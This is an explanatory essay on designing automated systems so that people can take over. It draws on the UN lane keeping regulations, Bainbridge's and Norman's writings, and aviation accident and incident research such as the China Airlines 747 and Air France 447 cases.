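# Designing automated systems so that people can take over

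## What a takeover is and why it is hard

A takeover occurs when a person resumes a task that an automated system was performing, either in response to a signal or on their own initiative. Pilots take over from autopilots, plant operators from automatic controllers, and drivers from systems that steer and brake. Few automated systems can handle every condition, so designers usually keep a person available to step in. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have worried since at least the 1970s about what happens when that person has to act.

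Suppose a car is travelling along a motorway under an automated lane keeping system, which steers, accelerates and brakes without further input from the driver. The driver is watching a film on the built-in screen. Road works ahead have removed the lane markings. When the sensors detect this, the film stops, a warning lights up and a tone sounds. Four seconds later the driver still has not reacted, so the warning grows stronger and the seat begins to vibrate. The driver looks up, sees the cones, checks the mirror, takes the wheel and, after weaving a little, settles the car into the temporary lane. If the driver had done nothing, the car would have begun braking to a standstill, no sooner than ten seconds after the first warning. These timings come from *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which sets the conditions for approving such systems. The regulation's term for the signal is "transition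 demand"; researchers mostly say "takeover request".

The episode has six stages: the automation acts, a limit approaches, a signal reaches the person or goes unnoticed, the person works out the situation, control passes, and the system stabilises. These stages can come out of order. A startled driver may grab the wheel before understanding what is happening on the road. The regulation allows for this by making the Steering force and duration needed for an override depend partly on whether the driver is attentive, for instance looking at the road ahead. Sometimes no signal comes, and the person has to notice the limit unaided. The takeover continues after the driver's hands reach the wheel, until the system stabilises. The car in the example weaves a little during this stage, and worse weaving could take a car out of its lane.

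### How control comes back

Some takeovers are planned, such as when the route leaves the motorway at a known exit. For these, the regulation requires the car to request the takeover early enough that it could stop before the exit even if the driver never responded. A car that holds 130 km/h for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, normally the hardest braking the rules intend for this manoeuvre, needs about 19 seconds and 520 metres to stop. It therefore has to make the request at least that far before the exit, unless it slows down while it waits.

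Other requests come without advance notice, because of missing lane markings, bad weather, an approaching ambulance or a load that has fallen from a lorry. In these cases the regulation can only require the system to make the request as soon as it detects the problem, so the time left to the driver depends on the range of its sensors.

People also take over when the system hasn't asked them to. They may notice something the sensors missed, distrust the automation, or prefer to do the job themselves. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that she knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

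In the remaining kind of takeover, which is forced, the automation disengages (stops performing its task) because a computer, a sensor or the power supply has failed. The regulation lets the car start its stopping manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure, without the ten-second wait. It also allows for the possibility that the system may by then be unable to meet the other requirements, and requires only that it "aim at enabling a safe transition of control".

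Drivers make much the same hand movements in every takeover, but a driver who has been expecting an exit for two minutes is in a far better position than one whose automation has just failed in a bend. A design that works well for the first driver may be useless to the second.

### Four terms

A person is *out of the loop* when they do not know what a system is currently doing because they no longer control it directly. A driver who has been reading for twenty minutes does not know whether there is a motorcycle in the next lane. The "loop" is probably the control loop of engineering, the cycle of sensing a change and responding to it. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, traced the phrase to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control. The specialists in their group, who came from universities, research institutes and carmakers, disagreed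 about what the loop was.

The definition they settled on is based on physical control and monitoring. A driver who steers and monitors the situation is in the loop, one who monitors while the automation steers is *on* the loop, and one who does not monitor is out of the loop. Even a driver who daydreams with both hands on the wheel is out of the loop, so their use of the term is somewhat wider than the one above. They treat the three states as regions of a continuum.

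Monitoring, as they use the term, also requires more than looking at the road. They tie it to situation awareness, a concept from the researcher Mica Endsley that means perceiving what is around, understanding what it means and projecting what it will do next. A driver who has just looked up may have perceived the surroundings without yet understanding them or projecting what will happen next, so judging a takeover by when the eyes return to the road can be misleading.

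*Brittleness* is the tendency of a system to work well in the conditions it was designed for and fail abruptly outside them. For example, a lane keeping system may hold its line for hundreds of kilometres, then lose it within a second where the lane markings end. The driver can learn very little about that failure from the kilometres when the system worked.

A *mode error* is an action that would be right in one mode of a system but is taken while the system is in another. For example, a driver might relax their grip in a bend because they believe the steering assistance is working, when it is only in stand-by. The mistake is easy to make because a system can be "on" without steering. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers assistance systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision, defines an "on" mode that includes stand-by, in which the system produces no control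 output.

An *automation surprise* happens when automation does something its operator did not expect or cannot explain. For example, an airliner may level off while its crew expects it to keep descending. Mode errors cause many of these surprises, but a failed sensor can cause one without any mistake by the crew. Accident investigations and simulator studies have documented both kinds in aviation.

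### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge still offers the classic explanation of why a competent person can find it hard to resume a job they know. She wrote mainly about process industries such as chemical production, where automatic controllers had taken over routine operation and operators stood by for abnormal situations.

Bainbridge argues that designers may see operators as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove them. But designers can only automate what they know how to automate, which tends to be the easy part. Operators are left with what she called "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often with little support for doing them. The two tasks that matter most here are watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

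Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner makes the output swing back and forth around the target. The experienced operator knows how large a correction to make and when to make it. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a beginner. After making a correction, they have to wait for the result, and if it is bad, they cannot tell whether a fault in the plant or their own clumsy correction caused it. Undoing clumsy corrections adds to their workload. The plant is probably already malfunctioning when they take over, so they need to be more skilled and less busy than usual.

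A takeover also requires two kinds of knowledge, which decay at very different speeds. One is long-term knowledge of how the process behaves, which lets an operator invent a response to a fault nobody has seen before. People build this knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, and they retrieve it easily only if they use it often. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. Bainbridge suspected that the automation of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run the plants by hand, and that their successors would lack those skills.

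Current knowledge is the operator's sense of what the process is doing now and where it is heading. Bainbridge observed that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They formed predictions and partly made decisions, which were more useful than raw readings but took longer to acquire. An operator who switches from monitoring to control because of an alarm has none of this knowledge, and if they must act quickly, they act on minimal information.

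Bainbridge concluded from Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies, published in 1950, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Even an attentive operator can judge only whether the controller's decisions look acceptable, because the controller may weigh more variables, faster, than any person can follow. The controller is there because it does the job better than the operator, and if human judgement was not good enough to make those decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve them.

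The automation may also hide a developing fault. A controller that keeps correcting for the fault holds the readings steady, so operators see the trend only once it is beyond control. Donald Norman, the design researcher, later attributed such problems to this kind of missing feedback rather than to too much automation.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators almost never get to practise taking over during real operation.

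Her paper is a five-page argument with no takeover experiment, and some of the studies she cites found that automation sometimes helped. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand but performed better with the autopilot in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when the environment was abnormal and more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. So automation can leave people better prepared, at least when they would otherwise be overloaded.

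Decades later, the evidence for cars was still thin. Merat and colleagues described the idea that automation undermines drivers' ability to intervene as common but "currently without concrete evidence". They did cite studies from the 1970s and 1980s in which pilots who were not in manual control were slower to detect changes in how the controls behaved and recovered less well. They also reported that drivers generally look away from the road more as the level of automation rises.

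Some parts of the argument probably apply to driving more than others. Someone who uses automation on the motorway and drives by hand everywhere else gets regular practice, so their skills may fade slowly or only a little. But their knowledge of where the surrounding cars are goes out of date within seconds of looking away.

### Who has to keep watching

Whether a driver may look away depends on the level of automation. The usual scale, from the standards body SAE International, runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The boundary that matters for takeovers is between levels 2 and 3.

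At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver must supervise it throughout. Under the United Nations rules for these assistance systems, the driver always remains responsible, because the system cannot recognise or handle every situation. From level 3 up, the system performs the whole driving task within the conditions it was built for, and the driver may do something else, though a level 3 driver must still respond when asked. At levels 4 and 5 the system no longer depends on a person to reach a safe state.

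Automated lane keeping like that in the opening example is on the far side of that boundary. RDW's *ALKS*, an explanatory page by the Dutch vehicle authority, describes it as the first step from systems for which the driver is ultimately responsible to systems for which the manufacturer is. The driver is still not allowed to sleep or climb into the back. The car must keep checking that the driver is available to respond, and must request a takeover if the driver is out of the seat for more than a second.

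In Merat's terms, a level 2 driver is supposed to stay on the loop, while a level 3 driver is out of it by design. But a level 2 driver has the monitoring job that Bainbridge thought people could not do for long, so level 2 is not necessarily safer for takeovers. According to the rules for level 2, drivers tend to trust a better system more and so supervise it less. The rules require the car to check the driver's hands, eyes or both, but also state that such checks cannot directly detect a wandering mind.

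### Minutes in the air, seconds on the road

Much of what designers know about takeovers comes from aviation, where crews often have more time to take over than drivers do. An airliner cruising at 11,000 metres that starts losing 2,000 metres a minute, a very steep descent, would take more than five minutes to reach sea level, and it normally has two trained pilots on board. Crews have less time near the ground, and during a landing they may have no more than a driver.

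A car at 130 km/h covers 36 metres every second, so it reaches a stationary obstacle 100 metres ahead in under three seconds. An automated lane keeping system must normally wait ten seconds before beginning its stopping manoeuvre, and in that time the car travels 360 metres. A road is much simpler to read than a chemical plant, so a driver should not need the quarter of an hour that Bainbridge's operators gave themselves. The time a driver does need has to be measured, and it depends on what counts as having taken over.

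Bainbridge proposed that whether a person or a machine responds to a failure should depend on how fast the failure develops. If a process can keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong, a person can shut it down. If it fails within seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. When failures develop at a speed between these two, operators can sometimes gain time with responses they have practised on a realistic simulator until they no longer need to think. She classed nuclear reactors among the processes that fail fast and contrasted them with aircraft.

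Cars fall into both groups, depending on the hazard. The lane keeping regulation, following much the same logic as Bainbridge, requires the system to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent and allows it to delay handing over control until the danger has passed. A driver supervising a level 2 system cannot count on that protection. If the system fails to recognise a stopped lorry, it issues no takeover request, and the driver has only the remaining two or three seconds to notice the lorry, realise that the car is not going to brake, and brake.

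## Norman's argument: missing feedback, not too much automation

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), Donald Norman argued that crews lost track of what was happening because poorly designed automation gave them too little feedback. Norman, then a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, wrote the paper for a Royal Society meeting in June 1989. At the time, many people blamed accidents in high-risk industries on "overautomation". They argued that machines had taken over so much of the work that the people in charge lost track of what was happening and lost their skills. Norman agreed about these symptoms but did not think the amount of automation caused them. The version printed in 1990, *Problem of Automation*, has almost the same abstract.

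Norman thought most of automation's effects were good, and accident rates had fallen as airlines introduced it. But he worried that it cut people off from the systems they were running. He borrowed an example from Shoshana Zuboff's research on a paper mill, where operators had once walked the floor, smelling, hearing and feeling the process. They now sat above it in an air-conditioned glass room, and their meters gave them less information than their senses had.

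### Three cases from aviation

The clearest of Norman's three cases is a fuel leak, which a captain described in a voluntary report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System dated February 1987. A three-engined airliner had just levelled off at 35,000 feet (10,700 metres). The second officer, who worked as flight engineer, told the captain that the level in tank 3 was dropping even though he was feeding all three engines from tank 2. The captain sent him into the cabin to look at the wing. While he was away, the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft then tended to roll. Fuel was streaming out of one wing, the aircraft was about 900 kilograms out of balance, and the autopilot had been holding the wheel to the right to keep the aircraft level.

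This is *silent compensation*, in which automation corrects for a growing problem without indicating that it is doing so. Bainbridge had described the same effect in process plants. Here the autopilot turns the wheel to keep the aircraft at the desired bank, so the fault shows up only in the size of the correction. The crew get their first obvious sign of trouble when the correction has reached its maximum and the autopilot can no longer compensate.

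On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet (12,500 metres) when its outer right engine lost power. In Norman's short account, the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the crew then had too little time to work out the cause before the aircraft rolled and dived. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s official *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives a more complicated account, in which the crew knew about the engine. The flight engineer saw that it was not responding to the throttle and told the captain that it had flamed out. The first officer said that the airspeed was falling.

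They did not know how hard the autopilot was working. Pilots normally counter a failed engine with the rudder, but this autopilot could use only the ailerons and spoilers, the surfaces on the wings that control roll. It could turn the wheel by about 23 degrees and no further. The flight recorder preserved the sequence:

| Time (Pacific) | Wheel turned left | Bank of the aircraft | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
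| 10:11:05 | 0° | level | Engine about to stick at low thrust |
| 10:12:30 | 7° | 2° left | Crew trying to restore the engine |
| 10:13:05 | 20° | 3° left | Engine has flamed out |
| 10:13:43 | 23° | 3° left | Autopilot at its limit |
| 10:13:58 | 23° | level | Aircraft rolling slowly to the right |
| 10:14:33 | 22° | 23° right | Aircraft losing height |
| 10:14:50 | 20° | 64° right | Captain disconnects the autopilot |

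For more than two and a half minutes the bank hardly changed while the wheel turned from its centre to its limit. The wheel was not part of the captain's regular instrument scan. He was watching the airspeed, which fell from about 250 to 221 knots, and he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. By then the aircraft was almost on its side. It rolled right over and fell to 9,500 feet (2,900 metres) before he regained control. All 274 people on board survived, two of them with serious injuries.

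The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, which is Norman's point. But it named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments as the probable cause, and it found that the crew had had "more than enough time" to react. The procedure in his training manual for an engine failure with the autopilot on was to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred, then disengage the autopilot. The roll was also visible for the last fifty seconds on the attitude indicator, right beside the airspeed indicator.

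So this crew needed to hear that the autopilot had almost run out of roll control, and a remark that something was wrong would have been of little use to them. This is a stricter requirement than the one Norman drew from the case, because the message has to include how much control is left.

Norman included his remaining case because it involves no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, killing the captain and seriously injuring the first officer and six passengers. The first officer had told the captain that they were too low and got no answer. The captain hardly ever answered such calls, although the airline's rules required it, and he often flew low. He was also the president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. Norman believed that the captain was by then incapacitated, possibly dead from a heart attack, and that the first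 officer took his silence for normal behaviour. A human partner who gives no feedback can leave a colleague as far out of the loop as an autopilot can.

### The autopilot and the first officer

Norman then offered two thought experiments. In the first, a captain hands the aircraft to the autopilot, and a fuel leak or a weakening engine begins to pull it to one side. The autopilot compensates, so unless the crew happen to notice, they don't learn of the problem until the autopilot can no longer correct for it. In the second, the captain hands the aircraft to the first officer, who flies it by hand. From the captain's point of view this is also automation, since somebody else is doing the flying. But a first officer who had to hold the wheel further and further over would probably tell the captain, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more".

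The remark is useful even though it contains no diagnosis. In the fuel leak, the second officer didn't know why the gauge was dropping, but his comment prompted one person to look at the wing and another to look around the cockpit, where he saw the wheel. Norman also relied on his colleague Edwin Hutchins, who had studied ship navigation teams and found that their constant talk kept everyone informed, trained newcomers and caught errors.

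He didn't number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. In any complex task, equipment will sometimes fail and unexpected things will happen. People are there to deal with them. If automation could handle everything, it would need neither operators nor feedback.
2. People can deal with an unexpected event only if they are up to date with the state of the system, so they need continual feedback while everything is still going well.
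3. The automation of 1989 had an intermediate level of intelligence. It could take control from people, but it could not handle every abnormality, and it could not report on its own work as naturally as a colleague does.
4. Designers leave the feedback out because the device works without it. An engineer with orders to build an automatic controller has finished when the controller controls.
5. The people who must take over are therefore out of the loop just when the automation reaches its limit. To fix this, designers should make the automation either less intelligent or more so.

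Each half of the conclusion makes some sense given the numbers from the 747, although the two look contradictory. If a weaker autopilot had given up at 10 degrees of wheel, the captain would have had to take over about two minutes earlier, with the wings nearly level. He might still have handled it badly, but the aircraft would have been easy to handle. Norman spoke of removing some existing automation, which presumably has a similar effect because it leaves more of the work to people.

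Unless automation never needs a person to take over, Norman's argument supports making it more intelligent only in the sense of making it able to report on what it is doing. Norman wrote that the automation was "not powerful enough", which a reader could also take to mean that it should be better at flying. But flying better without giving more feedback could make the eventual takeover worse. If the 747's autopilot had been able to use the rudder, it might have held the wings level for much longer while the speed kept falling, and the captain would have been just as uninformed at the end.

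Norman summed up his position by calling for "a soft, compliant technology, not a rigid, formal one". He didn't define these terms, but from the context he seems to mean that a soft technology allows for errors, keeps people informed all the time and adapts the amount of feedback to the people and the problem. The terms "brittle" and "automation surprise" fit the paper's subject but do not occur in it. They are used chiefly by David Woods, Nadine Sarter and their colleagues, who studied how people cope with automated systems, including those in airline cockpits.

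### Why one fault is easy and the next one is not

An engineer who reads about the fuel leak will probably want to add a warning for it. Norman wrote that any competent computer scientist could program a monitor for fuel loss or for an autopilot's corrections. An ordinary autopilot is designed only to hold a steady state, so tracking its corrections requires another layer. That layer could compare the wheel's current position with its position when the crew engaged the autopilot, and signal when the difference becomes unusual.

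But the next incident will involve a different system and a slightly different anomaly. A falling level in tank 3 is normal on most flights, since tanks empty as the aircraft burns fuel. It was abnormal on this flight because the crew had set the system to draw fuel only from tank 2. To detect that, a program needs information about what each setting implies for each tank, and to detect the next anomaly it needs similar information about the engines, the hydraulics and the electrical supply. Norman thought this would take a knowledge base covering the aircraft's systems and a program able to reason about them. Artificial intelligence laboratories were working on both in 1989, but nobody had solved the general problem.

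Even a program that detected every anomaly would need a good way to report them, and Norman said nobody knew how to do that. Separate alarms on each instrument, each with its own threshold, had already given crews too many unreliable warnings, and systems that commented on everything were like a nagging back-seat driver. He wanted feedback that was continual but unobtrusive, like normal conversation in a cockpit. No machine of the time could converse that way, and it is an open question whether language models can now do so reliably.

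Norman may have overstated the gap between detecting a known fault and detecting faults in general. The lost engine and the leaking tank were unrelated faults, but both turned the control wheel. A monitor that tracked only how much the autopilot was correcting would have caught both without any information about engines or fuel. It would have missed the mismatch between the tanks, and it would miss any fault that puts no load on the controls. Still, designers can get a good deal of warning by measuring these corrections, without first solving the problem of machine reasoning.

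### The wheel in plain view

In both autopilot cases the crew could have seen the problem, because the autopilot flew the aircraft by moving the same wheel the pilots used. Norman acknowledged that there was no lack of information "in the technical sense". The trouble, he wrote, was that no person or system commented on it.

The wheel was easy to miss, as a footnote in Norman's paper illustrates. While writing the paper, he took part in an informal re-creation of the fuel leak in a NASA Boeing 727 simulator with full motion and a full outside view. The second officer had read the report of the original incident but still failed to notice the position of the wheel, because the normal work of the cockpit drew his attention elsewhere. The researchers who analysed the session also decided that the wheel was not a very salient clue.

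It was one informal session, so it shows that a forewarned professional can miss the clue but not how often this happens. Norman's group planned a careful replication and a formal experiment on the two thought experiments. He mentions no results from either study in his 2005 writing for a design magazine or his 2014 keynote on automated vehicles. In the 1989 paper, Norman asks the reader to imagine the comparison central to his argument, between a silent autopilot and a first officer who talks, and he does not discuss it in either later work.

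One could object that a signal in plain view is feedback, and that the captain failed to pay attention to it. The NTSB came close to this view when it faulted the captain's monitoring. Both descriptions can be true, but the first suggests training captains to look at the wheel, while Norman's suggests designing the system so that the growing correction is hard to overlook. The simulator session is weak evidence for changing the design, since knowing about the earlier incident did not help the second officer. People judging a takeover design should therefore not accept the argument that it is enough for the information to be somewhere on the display.

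### Are human colleagues any better?

Norman's thought experiments assume a colleague who speaks up, but his evidence includes people who did not. To show that the Cape Cod crash was not an isolated case, he quoted the NTSB's description of a United Airlines study in which captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated while flying an approach in a simulator. The aircraft hit the simulated ground in 25% of cases. The other crew member needed between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and first officers were markedly reluctant to take control. The quoted passage does not give the number of flights, so it's hard to know how reliable the 25% figure is.

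These results reflect poorly on human monitors, but they do not contradict Norman as directly as they seem to. The pretending captain plays the part of the silent autopilot, because he is flying and has stopped giving feedback, and the first officer plays the person who must take over. The study measured how long people take to act when whoever is flying goes quiet, and its results support Norman's view that silence is dangerous. It did not test whether a first officer who was struggling with the controls would say so.

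There is other evidence that pilots often fail to speak up. Dismukes, writing about distraction in the cockpit, cites the NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), which covers twelve years of airline accidents that the board attributed mainly to crew error. In 31 of 37 cases, a failure to monitor or challenge the pilot who was flying contributed to the accident. Because the review includes only accidents, it cannot show how often crews speak up on flights that end well, but it does show that a second person in the cockpit will not always make the remark that Norman imagined.

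Aviation dealt with the problem by making rules about how crew members talk to each other. *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter of the *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine* (2012) from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, describes 81 simulated incapacitations at an unnamed airline. The simulations showed that pilots needed a method for detecting subtle incapacitation, which led to the "two communication" rule. Under this rule, crew members should suspect incapacitation when a colleague fails to respond properly to two spoken messages, or to a single message about a significant deviation from the standard procedure or flight path. On the approach to Cape Cod, the first officer's call that they were too low would have been enough to trigger the rule. The rule is still in use. African Pilot (2025) reported that IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, had restated it in new recommendations.

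Training seems to help a great deal. In 1984 the medical director of a British airline reported on more than 1,300 subtle incapacitations that examiners had staged at critical moments during routine simulator checks. According to *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, only 1 in 400 ended in a simulated crash when nothing else was wrong with the aircraft. That is a hundredth of the rate in the United study, but much of the difference may be because these crews could anticipate the event. To allow for this, the chapter assumes that 1 in 100 real incapacitations at critical moments would end in a crash. It also assumes that only a tenth of flying time is critical, and so concludes that a second pilot makes a fatal accident from incapacitation 1,000 times less likely. The airline pilots' union ALPA still cites that factor in *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), when discussing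 plans to leave one pilot at the controls during cruise. Only a factor of 100 within the 1,000 reflects how well people take over, and it is an assumption, though a more cautious one than the simulator result.

There is less evidence from real flights. The FAA's *Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports* include a study of pilots who fell ill or became impaired on US airline flights between 1993 and 1998. Safety was seriously affected on 7 of 47 flights, and there were two nonfatal accidents. *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024), written for the European aviation regulator, found no reliable data on partial incapacitation, in which a pilot is only impaired, because nobody reports it systematically.

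So the colleague in Norman's thought experiment belongs to a crew whose members have learned to call out what they see and to expect an answer. Norman partly conceded this when he wrote that the captain's condition on Cape Cod would have been discovered if the two men had been "better socialized" and had followed the proper procedures. This is rather encouraging for designers. A machine may not be able to converse naturally, but engineers can copy the crew's rule, which specifies when to speak, what reply to expect, and what to do if no reply comes.

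### From feedback to collaboration

Norman later described his argument as more extreme than it was in the 1989 paper. In *There's an Automobile in HCI's Future*, a 2005 column for the magazine *Interactions*, he recalled having argued for "no automation or full automation", with the danger in between. In the 1989 paper, he called for automation that was either more or less intelligent than the kind then in use, with better feedback in either case, but he did not call for a choice between full automation and none.

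Norman later described the old paper, in his keynote to the Automated Vehicles Symposium (*The Human Side of Automation*, 2014), as a warning that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there". He now gave complacency as the reason. People who have watched a system work for hundreds or thousands of hours expect it to keep working, and their minds wander. This gets worse as the system becomes more reliable and leaves them less to do.

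The 1989 argument is about crews who lack information, and complacency hardly figures in it. The second officer who spotted the leaking tank was attentive, but the autopilot still masked the imbalance. In the keynote, the supervisor may have a good display and not be looking at it. Better feedback is an obvious remedy for a lack of information, but it helps an inattentive supervisor only if it regains their attention in time. Norman thought that a driver in trouble would have one or two seconds. Most drivers also get no further training after passing their test, whereas pilots practise emergencies in simulators, in many cases every six months.

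Norman's answer was "collaboration, not supervision". He complained that engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, a habit Bainbridge had criticised three decades earlier. He wanted them to start from what people do well, such as recognising patterns, setting goals and coping with the unexpected. Machines would do the precise, repetitive work and the long periods of monitoring. In a car, the driver would keep deciding where to go, where to turn and how fast to travel, and the automation would work out how much to steer, brake and accelerate. The driver would then always be active and would never have to take over after being uninvolved.

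In the new scheme, Norman still wanted the automation to give the driver feedback about its state and, most critically, about when it was nearing its limits. His examples were modest and already on the market, such as a steering wheel or seat that vibrates when the car drifts out of its lane, and a parking sensor that beeps faster as the obstacle gets closer. He warned that too many signals are worse than too few.

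The keynote is a statement of principles, and Norman presented no experiment in which making high-level decisions kept drivers ready to take over. A driver who has to choose speeds and turnings probably looks at the road more often than one who is watching a film. But a driver can tell a car to take the next exit without having seen the motorcycle beside it, so choosing the route doesn't guarantee being ready to steer. Experiments on different degrees of automation can test whether people stay ready when they keep part of the work. Norman regarded all this as advice for the transition to full automation. He described himself as a fan of the fully automated car and expected it to be the real solution to road accidents.

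The change of emphasis also suits cars better than the original argument did. In the fuel leak and the 747 accident, the problem built up gradually, and a growing correction could have served as an early warning. Some problems on the road also build up gradually, as when a lane keeping system has to steer harder and harder against a side wind, and the system could report these early. But when the lane markings stop, there is no growing correction to report, and even the best commentary would begin only at the moment of failure. The driver then needs to have been watching the road already, or to have been warned of a limit identified in advance, perhaps from a map.

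## How automation surprises people: the accident and incident record

Silent compensation, as in the fuel leak and the 747 accident, is one way automation catches people unprepared. Investigators and researchers have found several others, and a designer can look for each of them. Most of the evidence comes from airliners, because aviation has spent decades investigating accidents and collecting pilots' reports.

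### Mode changes that nobody notices

When automated flight control first came into airline service, the researcher Earl Wiener watched crews at work and found that they wanted to know what the automation was doing and why, how they had got into the current mode, and what the automation would do next. These systems can change mode without anyone touching a control. For example, when a pilot selects a climb to 30,000 feet, the autopilot starts in one mode, switches to a second near that altitude to level off, and then switches to a third to hold the altitude. The only sign of each switch may be a new abbreviation on a display.

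Nadine Sarter and David Woods asked airline pilots when automation had surprised them and watched crews train on unfamiliar aircraft. They used what they learned to design a simulated flight for an experiment published in 1994. The flight tested how well twenty airline pilots understood the flight management system, the computer that holds the planned route and guides the autopilot along it. The pilots could make the system work in standard situations, but they had gaps in their understanding of it and did not always know which mode was active. Sarter and Woods expected these gaps to matter most in unusual situations where time was short.

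Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings, a NASA scientist, summarized the early results in a 1997 handbook chapter, *Automation Surprises*. Sarter and Woods then ran full simulated flights on the Airbus A320, a more autonomous aircraft, and published the results in 2000. Mode errors and surprises still occurred, but there were now more situations in which pilots could intervene late, or fail to intervene, when the aircraft did something they did not want. These failures are harder to catch than a wrong button press, because a pilot who presses a button has a reason to check what happened, while nothing prompts a check when the automation changes mode by itself.

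In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) treated the problems as breakdowns in coordination between operators and machines. Like Norman, they doubted that the choice was between blaming too much automation and human error.

An Air Inter A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg in January 1992, killing 87 people. The investigators considered it a likely explanation that the crew had confused two descent modes, but they could not prove it. The crew set the descent with a single knob, which controlled either an angle or a rate depending on the mode. A display of "33" meant 3.3 degrees in one mode and 3,300 feet a minute in the other, which at approach speed is roughly four times as steep.

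Pilots may not be able to explain a surprise even when someone describes it to them. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which automation had behaved unexpectedly. The share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19% to 86%, depending on the event. Some functions seem much harder to understand than others, since general ignorance of automation would not explain such a wide range well. Designers can find out which functions are hard by asking users to explain them.

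### Settings that cause trouble later

Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched the 2012 reports from US airline crews to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, the same voluntary system that received the fuel leak report. Of 558 reports that mentioned automation, 234 described a surprise. For each surprise, they coded what triggered it, what surprised the crew, who noticed and how the crew recovered.

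Only 10 of the 234 crews said the surprise was an unexpected mode change. A crew that misses a mode change will report what the aircraft did afterwards, so hidden mode changes may be more common than this count suggests. In 149 cases (64%), the aircraft's speed or position had already changed substantially before the crew noticed anything. Deviations from the planned climb or descent were the largest group, with 48 cases. When the aircraft strayed sideways from its course, an air traffic controller noticed before the pilots 63% of the time.

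Trippe and Mauro could identify the trigger in 213 cases, and in 140 of these the pilots had made an error operating the automation. More than half of those errors happened while the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control. Typically, a controller changes the route, a pilot makes a mistake entering the change into the flight management system, and some time later the aircraft follows that entry and turns the wrong way. Over half of the surprises came during arrival and approach, when controllers make many such changes and pilots have little time to sort out the result.

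Designers should look for settings whose effects appear only later. A person can catch a wrong setting early if the system shows what it is going to do, but Trippe and Mauro complained that typical displays did not clearly show the programmed and predicted path.

In the 200 cases where the researchers could compare the level of automation before and after the crew responded, 45% of crews switched to manual control and 55% recovered with some automation still on. Some switched down to a simpler mode in which they set a heading or altitude directly. A design that offered only full automation or full manual control would not have given them that option.

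These are self-reports, and pilots who blamed a malfunction rarely reported what the mechanics found. But the problem has not disappeared since 2012. Hörhager (2025), in *Aircraft automation and human performance*, analysed 496 newer reports from the same system. He describes pilots as mostly positive about automation, but notes that it can add to their mental workload and reduce their situation awareness in critical situations.

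### A sudden disengagement: Air France 447

Only 11 of the 234 surprises were autopilot disconnections, but these give the crew the most to do at once. Rosenkrans (2015) reported in *Startle Update* that disengagements of automatic flight control had been rising steadily for at least a decade and often came minutes before accidents or incidents.

In the best-known case, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, at night and at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. The French investigation authority, the BEA, reconstructed what followed in its 2012 final report.

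Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, and the automatic thrust control disconnected soon after. The flight control computers also changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law, they prevent the aircraft from stalling however far the pilot pulls the stick back. A stall happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Alternate law lacks this protection, so pulling the stick far back, which is safe in normal law, can cause a fatal stall.

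The crew heard an alarm and saw messages about the autopilot, the thrust control and the lost protections. None of the messages identified the cause, which was unreliable airspeed readings. The pilots had to infer this from the readings themselves, one of which dropped from about 275 knots to 60. A stall warning also sounded briefly. The flight director, a pair of bars showing the pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and came back several times, and sometimes indicated that the pilot should raise the nose.

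The aircraft had been flying steadily, so the crew needed only to hold a known pitch and thrust until the speed readings returned, which took about a minute. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet and lost speed. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, his colleague said that they had lost the speeds. The stall warning began to sound continuously after 46 seconds, so the pilots had less than a minute to understand the failure before their own response created a much worse problem.

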